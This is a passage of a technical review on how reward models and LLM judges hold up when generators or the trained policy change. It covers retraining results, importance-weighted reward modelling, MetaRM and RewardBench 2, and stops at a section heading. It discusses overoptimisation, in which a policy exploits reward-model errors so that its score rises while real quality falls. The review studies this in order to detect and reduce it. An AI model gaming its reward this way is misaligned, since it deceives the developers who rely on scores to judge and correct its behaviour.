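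The three judges were built on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and each judge's generators excluded its own base model. GPT-4o wrote several critiques of every training pair, some with the right verdict and some with the wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the critiques with the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, makes those critiques more probable relative to the ones with the wrong verdict. A third recipe adds the two losses together.

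Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Singh and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and always picking the first response scores 0%.

### Four measures from four accuracies

Let A(weak, strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones, and likewise for the other combinations. Each measure is a difference between two accuracies. The numbers in the last column are invented.

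| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | 54 − 60 = −6 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | 61 − 54 = +7 |
| BackCompatibility | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | 59 − 60 = −1 |
| CompatibilityShift | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | 59 − 61 = −2 |

In the example, the old judge scores 6 points lower on strong models' responses than on weak models' responses. Retraining on strong models' responses raises the score on those responses by 7 points. On weak models' responses, the retrained judge scores 1 point lower than the old judge did, and 2 points lower than it does on strong models' responses.

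FutureProof and CompatibilityShift compare one judge on two test sets, so they also reflect any difference in difficulty between the sets. RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility compare two judges on the same pairs, which removes that problem.

### How the judges did

The next table gives accuracy in percent on DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training.

| Judge and recipe | A(weak, weak) | A(weak, strong) | A(strong, weak) | A(strong, strong) |
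|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
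| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on strong responses improved accuracy on them in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points. The average gain was 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more. But its table of accuracies shows a gain of only 4.4 points for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral-8B with both losses, and no clear trend with size.

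On weak responses, the retrained judges were on average 1.1 points less accurate than the old ones, with individual results ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and any single difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues tested only the Ministral and Mistral judges. The judges' performance fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points when they moved from weak to strong responses, and retraining improved it by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

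Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace the old one with little loss. That holds for average accuracy, but two judges with the same accuracy can disagree on many pairs. If each is right on 60 of 100 pairs, they may both be right on as few as 20. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes three changes that can follow when a newer version of a judge scores the same items. The average score can shift, the ranking of items can reverse, or the scores can stop separating good items from bad ones. Recalibration can correct a shifted average with little effort, but it can't restore a lost ranking.

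### Harder pairs or outdated training

A strong model's wrong answer may be subtler than a weak model's wrong answer to the same question, so matching the questions would not remove this difference. Singh and colleagues had not trained the base models on either group's responses, so those models can serve as a check. The table averages the DeepScaleR results over judges and recipes.

| Training | Tested on weak | Tested on strong |
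|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 31.6 |
| Weak responses | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Strong responses | 53.4 | 55.0 |

The untrained models' scores fell 3.5 points between the two test sets, and those of the judges trained on weak responses fell 3.6. Training on weak responses raised scores by about 19 points on both sets. The judges therefore retained almost all the benefit of training on older models when tested on newer ones, and the negative FutureProof values are poor evidence that they lost it. The comparison is imperfect because an untrained model's low score partly reflects position bias, which training may reduce by different amounts on the two sets.

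Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, provide separate evidence that strong models' errors are harder to catch. They had 15 general-purpose language models, with no extra training as judges, check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, the verifiers rejected far fewer of their wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of their right ones. A better verifier did not always help. On answers from strong generators, GPT-4o helped little more than Qwen2.5-7B.

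The gain from retraining is much better evidence of a mismatch, because both judges are tested on the same pairs. Training on strong responses added 23 points on the strong test set, four more than training on weak responses did. Better training material alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because on the weak test set the judge trained on strong responses was 1.1 points less accurate than the one trained on weak responses. On MMLU-Pro, judges trained on strong responses averaged 2.7 points higher on strong responses and 0.7 higher on weak ones, so better material could explain part of the gain there.

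Retraining may therefore not recover the whole drop when an old judge scores lower on a new model's responses. A sensible first step is to run the base model, without judge training, on both sets of responses and see how much its score drops too. These effects may also differ in size today, because Singh and colleagues included no reasoning models, whose long solutions often contain mistakes that the model later corrects.

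### Updating an old judge

Retraining from scratch repeats work, so Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on weak responses and trained them further on strong ones. These are the accuracies on new DeepScaleR questions, in percent.

| Judge | Test responses | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Strong | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Llama-8B | Weak | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
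| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

In the paper's results on strong responses, all three judges updated by continued training were about four points less accurate than the retrained ones, and only the Llama judge clearly improved on its starting point. These results contradict the paper's claim that continued training removes most of the advantage of retraining for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

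The comparison gives retraining an advantage, since the retrained judges made three passes over the strong responses and the updated ones made only one. Continued training was also sensitive to β, a DPO setting whose higher values keep the judge closer to its starting point. The table uses a β of 1. With a β of 0.1, Mistral-24B fell to 62.4% on strong responses, three points below where it started, despite training on such responses.

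Another approach is to update the verifier continuously. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to both write and check solutions, so the checking adapts as the solutions change.

### Familiar questions

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on fresh responses to their training questions, to separate the effect of new questions from that of new responses. On DeepScaleR, with the same generators, accuracy averaged 4.9 points lower on new questions than on training questions. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong responses with both losses.

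The untrained models scored only 0.3 points lower on the new questions, so the two sets were about equally hard and difficulty is not the explanation. The trained judges had seen which answer was right for every training question and may have remembered some of those answers. A test that reuses training questions with new responses would therefore overestimate a judge's accuracy on new questions. For a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, a developer could deliberately use this familiarity, but supplying a reference answer would be more direct.

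### Explicit and implicit reward models

A new generator can express the same content in different words, and some reward models handle this much better than others. The scalar models discussed so far are explicit reward models, which compute a score from the hidden state at the end of a response. DPO training also produces an implicit reward model, whose score is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

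where π is the probability that the trained language model gives the response and π_ref the probability before training. (Singh and colleagues' DPO judges do not use this score, because they state their verdict in text.)

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs. Across nine combinations of base model and dataset, the two kinds were equally accurate on average on held-out pairs from the training source, but the explicit models were 2.8 points more accurate on other datasets. In a more controlled test, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and replaced its responses with new ones from two Llama 3 models. The implicit model again did worse.

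One proposed explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognising them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, but the implicit model could not write a single valid route.

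Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a reliance on specific words. Suppose a language model answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 25%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 5%, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". With the hidden states held fixed, a small training step raises the model's raw score for "Yes" by some amount s and lowers the one for "No" by s. The probabilities must still add up to one, so every log probability also falls by (0.6 − 0.1)s = 0.5s. The net changes are

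Yes: +0.5s, Sure: −0.5s, No: −1.5s, Nope: −0.5s.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at 50% however long it trains. For example, the implicit reward for "Sure" falls by exactly as much as the reward for "Nope", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes".

In an explicit model, the same kind of step changes the score of a new response by

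ηg ⟨h_new, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h_new, h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the new response, the winner and the loser, η is the step size and g is a positive number. The words matter only through the hidden states. If the state for "Sure" has a larger inner product with the state for "Yes" than with the one for "No", its score rises.

Experiments that trained all the parameters showed the same weakness. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model had 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the wrong response.

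They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as both kinds of reward model on larger datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
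| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

GPT-4.1 reworded and translated the UltraFeedback responses, so the second row is similar to a test on a new generator that produces the same content. Even the explicit models lost almost nine points, although translating responses into French and Spanish changes them more than switching to a new English-language generator would.

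The ranking reverses in the third row, and reliance on words does not explain why. Explicit models seem safer when a new language model answers familiar kinds of questions, but they may not be safer on new subjects. Razin and colleagues reached similar conclusions about a generative reward model that uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

### Step labels that depend on the generator

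A change of generator can also make the labels themselves out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, labelled a step in a mathematics solution by having a language model finish the solution 16 times from that point. If a share p of the attempts reach the right answer, the step's label is

(1/k) log(1 − p + p eᵏ),

where a higher k makes the label more optimistic. With k = 2, a step from which a weak model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts gets a label of 0.48. If a stronger model succeeds from the same step in 14 of 16 attempts, the label is 0.94. The question and the step are identical, so this is preference shift as well as response shift. A reward model that learned the weak model's labels may reject a difficult approach that the stronger model could complete.

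Zhang and colleagues trained step-level and outcome-level reward models on solutions by Mistral-MetaMath-7B, which solves 29.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reward models then chose among solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which solves 51.0%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Solutions to choose from | MATH500, step | MATH500, outcome | GSM8K, step | GSM8K, outcome |
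|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| 16 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| 64 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 90.7 | 88.1 |

On solutions from the new generator, the outcome-level model did worse when choosing among 64 than among 16, and on GSM8K its choices were no better than a single answer. On solutions from the generator it had trained on, its accuracy kept rising up to 64. The step-level model still helped with the new generator, but it added only 6 points on MATH500, compared with 12 with the old generator. Some of that difference is expected, because a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes for the model to filter out.

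*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) also found the outcome-level model less robust than the step-level one, in a test of verifiers that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic. AUROC is the chance that a verifier scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5. On familiar data, the step-level and outcome-level models both scored 0.76, and the best generative verifier scored 0.96. On six unfamiliar datasets, the step-level model averaged 0.69, the outcome-level model 0.54 and the generative verifier 0.85. However, the incorrect translations were created by altering correct ones, and a new language model might make different mistakes.

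Neither result shows that step-level models are generally more robust, since Lee and colleagues found outcome-level models at least as good across 14 subjects. Generative models have shown an advantage in more settings. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found it in value models, which are used during reinforcement learning to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. The generative value model stayed reliable as the policy changed, while the discriminative one got worse.

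## Reward models during reinforcement learning, when the trained model changes

Singh and colleagues' judges were given unfamiliar responses because developers had released newer models. In reinforcement learning, training against the reward model produces the unfamiliar responses. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well only because of the reward model's errors. After enough updates, the score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

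The usual way of studying overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Paying people to judge every new response would cost too much, so a large reward model, called the gold model, replaces them. The gold model labels the training pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. Researchers can then compare the two models' scores at any point in the policy's training.

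Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to response shift and try to correct it by reweighting the original preference pairs, without collecting new labels. Their explanation is sound for any reward model that cannot represent the true preferences, but the reweighting probably accounts for only a small part of their method's gains.

### Why more data would not prevent it

A misspecified reward model cannot match the true reward exactly, so training finds the parameters that fit best on average over the training responses. More labels on the same responses only bring the model closer to that fit. Let π₁ be the policy that generated the training responses, πᵢ the policy at a later point in training, and Lᵢ(θ) the expected Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from πᵢ. Training on unlimited labels for π₁'s responses minimises L₁, but the next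 policy update needs the parameters θ* that minimise Lᵢ.

The error carries over to the policy, because a policy optimised for the old model's scores generally earns less under θ* than one optimised for θ*. If annotators prefer longer answers only up to 200 words, but the reward model has learned that longer is always better, training makes the policy's answers longer. Their true quality rises up to 200 words and then falls, while their score keeps rising.

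### The weight of a response pair

Importance weighting estimates the loss on new pairs from old ones. Writing ℓ for the loss on one pair,

Lᵢ(θ) = Σ Pᵢ(pair) ℓ(pair) = Σ P₁(pair) × [Pᵢ(pair) / P₁(pair)] × ℓ(pair).

The average loss on new pairs therefore equals the average loss on old pairs after multiplying each by the ratio in brackets. Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the prompt, the two responses and the label. The prompt and label terms are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

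w = [πᵢ(y_w | x) πᵢ(y_l | x)] / [π₁(y_w | x) π₁(y_l | x)].

Suppose the winner's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 and the loser's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The ratios of new to old probability are 3 and 0.6, so the pair's weight is their product, 1.8. The cancellation holds only if prompts and preferences stay the same, so these weights cannot correct for a change in either.

In the length example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 training pairs contain answers over 200 words, while 90% of the new policy's pairs do. Each long pair then gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each short pair gets 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The 1,000 long pairs now count as 9,000 and the 9,000 short pairs as 1,000, so the retrained reward model learns to prefer shorter answers. This preference is right for the new policy's answers but wrong for the old ones, so the policy must not change much before the next correction.

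### Why long responses are hard to reweight

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so small changes to each token's probability compound. If the new policy makes every token in a 100-token response 1.05 times as likely, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If it makes every token 0.95 times as likely, the ratio is about 0.006. A pair's weight is the product of two such ratios, so two responses with a ratio of 131 each give a weight of about 17,000.

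A few pairs can then dominate the training data. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. If one of 100 pairs has a weight of 131 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about three.

Developers can reduce this variance by accepting some bias. One technique, flattening, raises each weight w to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the weight of 1.8 becomes 1.34. Another technique replaces w with w / (α + (1 − α)w), which cannot exceed 1 / (1 − α), or 10 when α = 0.9.

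Ackermann and colleagues also prove an error bound, which shows what large weights cost. If θ̃ are the parameters that minimise the weighted loss on N pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Lᵢ(θ̃) − Lᵢ(θ*) ≤ 4W ℜ_N + W C √((2/N) ln(2/δ)).

W is the largest possible weight, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well this kind of model can fit random labels on N examples, and it shrinks as N grows. With unlimited data, the right side goes to zero, a guarantee that unweighted training lacks. With limited data, the bound can be too large to guarantee anything. For 100,000 pairs, C = 5 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.04 when W = 1 and 5.6 when W = 131, which is more than the largest possible loss. N must grow with the square of W to keep that term constant.

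### Retraining in stages

In principle the weights change after every policy update, and retraining the reward model that often would take far too long. Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains it only between long stages:

1. Train the reward model on the labelled pairs, with no weights in the first stage.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 of its own responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.
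3. Compute how likely each old response is under the new policy, weight the pairs accordingly, and retrain the reward model.
4. Return to step 2.

OCRM also changes the reference policy that the trained model is penalized for moving away from. Ordinary training uses π₁ as the reference throughout, because the reward model is most accurate near π₁. OCRM switches the reference to the latest policy at the start of each stage, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate there. It also resets the value network, which predicts rewards during PPO and is of little use once the reward model changes. In a run with a one-billion-parameter model, three stages of OCRM took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

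Shorter stages worked worse, perhaps because a newly reset value network makes poor predictions at first.

### Results on summaries and chat

The main experiments used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the gold model. The policies summarised Reddit posts or answered short chatbot requests. The comparison included PPO, DPO and two methods that try to account for the changing policy. Reward Learning on Policy (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*) adds synthetic labels on the policy's own responses. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by the new policy's probabilities for the two responses, without dividing by the old ones. In the example above, WPO's weight would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A pair whose probabilities had stayed at 0.6 and 0.3 would also get 0.18, although its correct weight is 1.

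The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
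| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Reward Learning on Policy | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

With three stages, OCRM beat the best other method by 8 to 11 points on summaries and by 1 or 2 points on chat. Only the first column averages several runs, so the chat results could be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and evaluator, the win rate on summaries was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three stages of OCRM. The gains don't depend on one gold model, although no people judged the responses in either test.

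Further stages brought smaller gains. In a single run on summaries, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

### How much the weights contribute

The language model experiments used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9, which leave very little of the correction. A weight can be at most 10^0.001, or 1.002, and a pair that has become 10⁴⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.91. The reward model therefore trains on almost the same weighted data in every stage, and the error bound does not apply, because it requires the full weights.

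An ablation also suggests that the weights contribute little. In single runs on summaries, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the penalty's reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement came from letting the policy move further from its starting point in steps. A weaker penalty towards π₁ also helped, but less than OCRM did.

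The remaining one to four points are within the noise of single runs. In another set of runs, the win rate was 74.4% with η = 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003 and 74.3% with 0.01 (the last two without the α adjustment). There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be worst. Retraining may also help independently of the weights, because a retrained reward model may make different mistakes from the ones the policy has learned to exploit. The experiments do not include a run with a retrained but unweighted reward model, which would test this.

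A toy problem provides better evidence for importance weighting. In it, an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and PPO stagnated. With reweighted models, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. Importance weighting can evidently work when the reward model is badly misspecified and the weights are manageable. For responses of a hundred tokens, the weights become manageable only after heavy flattening.

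### Responses that the old data do not contain

Reweighting cannot add information about responses that nobody labelled. If the probability of a kind of response rises from one in a million to one in ten, a set of 100,000 old responses probably contains no example of it, so there is nothing to reweight. If the set does contain an example, that response's ratio of new to old probability is 100,000. The estimate is right on average over many such datasets, but a developer has only one.

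OCRM also needs the probability that the original generator assigned to each response. A developer can compute this if the labelled responses came from a known model. Pooled preference data often come from many generators, including commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, so OCRM would need an approximation to work on them.

Fresh labels solve both problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the standard procedure, in which developers keep collecting responses from the current policy, have people compare them, and periodically retrain the reward model. Lang and colleagues object that repeated rounds complicate the system and that keeping label quality high takes a lot of work. But neither they nor Ackermann and colleagues ran an experiment with fresh labels, so we can't tell from their results how much performance a developer loses by not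 collecting them.

### Synthetic labels from the policy's own responses

Reward Learning on Policy replaces the fresh labels with preferences guessed from agreement among the policy's responses. After ordinary PPO, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt. A smaller language model groups responses that imply one another, and so presumably mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least five responses, its highest-scoring member is paired with a random response from outside the group and labeled as the preferred one. Lang and colleagues then retrain the reward model on human and synthetic pairs together and train a new policy from the original starting point.

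The synthetic labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model labeled pairs of responses and 52% when the policy labeled them. The win rate against responses from an older OpenAI model on 805 AlpacaFarm instructions was still higher with the retrained reward model (50.2%) than with PPO (46.8%). With human labels and human evaluators, the win rates were 57.4% with the retrained reward model and 55.1% with PPO. Both gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

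A second variant trains the reward model, without creating labels, to represent two of the policy's responses to the same prompt similarly, so that it keeps what they share and discards surface differences. The drawback is that a reward model must also tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt, though it still learns to do that from the human-labeled pairs. This variant reached 49.1% on AlpacaFarm.

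Agreement is a reasonable guide to quality when a question has one right answer, but the filter tends to reject open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe one's day in five words. The new data therefore have the poorest coverage of the requests for which the reward model matters most. The synthetic winners also averaged 510 characters and the losers 449, which could strengthen a preference for length. Ackermann and colleagues found that the synthetic labels helped one chat policy but left three others worse than PPO. They tested their own implementation because they found no public one.

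### Widening score gaps with meta-learning

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in PPO training. They found that the differences between the reward model's scores for each pair became less spread out as training progressed, and concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish responses. The responses may also have become more alike, since reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, and then smaller differences would be correct.

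Their method, which also appeared at the AAAI conference as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (2025), uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. For k responses to one prompt with scores r₁ to r_k, it defines

J = (2/k²) Σ_{i<j} σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|),

which grows as the scores spread out. Each training step has two parts. The program first makes a temporary copy of the parameters that increases J,

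θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).

It then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at θ′ and applies it to the original parameters,

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

Here η and α are step sizes. Dou and colleagues intend this to give more influence to old preference pairs that also help separate the new responses.

A score gap of 1 contributes σ(1) = 0.73 to J whether the order is right or wrong, so the correct order has to come from the old labels. The update also does not guarantee wider gaps. In a model with one parameter θ, where J = θ and the preference loss is (θ − 1)², ordinary training ends at θ = 1. With η = 0.1, the meta-learning update stops when θ + 0.1 = 1, so J ends at 0.9 instead of 1. Real networks are more complicated, and Dou and colleagues did measure more widely spread scores after training with their method.

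This retraining alternated with PPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response over one from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 39 | 51 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 55 |
| 3 | 69 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 64 | 67 | 78 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 |

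The policy from the best round also beat ordinary PPO. It won 54% of comparisons and lost 15% on harmlessness, won 65% and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 62% and lost 31% on summaries. These margins are large, but each test used only 100 prompts, and choosing the best round by its results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The later rounds also gave the policy more training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward model.

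Performance fell in the last round of all three tasks, and human evaluators saw the same declines. On Anthropic's data, the reward kept rising in round four, so overoptimisation had probably returned. Dou and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

All these methods use old preferences to judge new responses. So does DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury also tried during policy training. As a result, none of them can detect that people dislike something that appears only in the new responses.

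### Benchmark accuracy and two uses of a reward model

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that accuracy predicts how useful the model is. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. In the sixth, it has to give equally valid answers similar scores and score all of them above the wrong ones.

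Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted well how reward models performed in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model, and used each of 113 reward models to select from them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses selected with it was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among only the best few.

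It was a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in separate runs, and measured each resulting model's average score on nine tasks. The table shows the average result for each group. "Familiar prompts" means the reward model's training data included the collection the PPO prompts came from.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
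|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts | 9 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Tulu lineage, other prompts | 2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct lineage | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Tulu lineage, very low accuracy | 3 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with the very inaccurate reward models raised that score only a little or lowered it a lot, so some accuracy is necessary. But accuracy made little difference among the nine reward models in the first row. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet all nine policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

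### When reward model and policy have different lineages

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses in best-of-N sampling, but they barely improved the policy. Differences in training data do not explain this. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 67.9 on RewardBench 2 and led to a policy score of 60.4, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9 but led to policy scores of only 54.5 and 55.8. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not remove the gap.

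The two lineages, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, share a base model and differ only in their later training. All the PPO experiments used reward models with the same tokeniser as the policy, because mixing tokenisers is complicated, so they don't show what would happen with a more distant family such as Qwen.

The same Tulu model wrote the best-of-N candidates and served as the starting policy. The Llama-based reward models could therefore rank the policy's initial responses well, so inaccuracy on those responses can't explain their failure. A plausible cause is response shift, with these models becoming inaccurate sooner as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give higher scores to responses from their own base model's family, so a Llama-based model may reward stylistic features that have little to do with quality.

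The Llama-based models may instead have given the policy's responses scores that were too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that both the accuracy and the variance of a reward model's scores affect reinforcement learning. Measuring both on the policy's responses throughout PPO would help to separate these explanations. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

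The result for unfamiliar prompts is less clear, because the two reward models in the second row were also worse at best-of-N sampling than the first group. Their policies may have performed worse partly because the reward models were less accurate on these tasks from the start.

### Earlier evidence from human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how nine reward models affected people's preferences for the language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model labelled a better and a worse response per prompt, and a separate copy of the Llama model was trained on each reward model's labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few unaltered models.

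The untrained Llama model was rated 1178. The nine trained copies were rated between 1172 and 1216, four of them slightly below the untrained model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the copies' ratings, while their accuracy on human preferences from Chatbot Arena correlated with the ratings at 0.77. With only nine models, the true value of that second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

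Lineage had no obvious effect in this experiment. Two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Gemma 2, led to ratings of 1176 and 1173. A model built on InternLM2 led to 1204, ahead of three reward models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. The comparison is rough because most of these models also differ in their training data. But the result fits the idea that lineage matters mainly when the policy changes, since the reward models here scored only responses that the Llama model had written before training.

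Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest results across prompt categories, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following, tended to predict the ratings better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. A developer choosing between reward models trained on pooled data should therefore compare their results in their worst categories as well as their averages, using responses from the policy they will train.

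## Detecting inputs that a reward model was not trained for

Dou and colleagues needed GPT-4 or human evaluators to tell when their policy had begun to exploit the reward model, because the reward itself kept rising. A detector that needs no fresh labels would warn developers earlier and more cheaply. Researchers have proposed several, and most can detect at least some unusual inputs. There is much less evidence that they detect wrong scores, and detectors that only compare reward models with one another cannot find an error that all the models share.

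### Translated summaries

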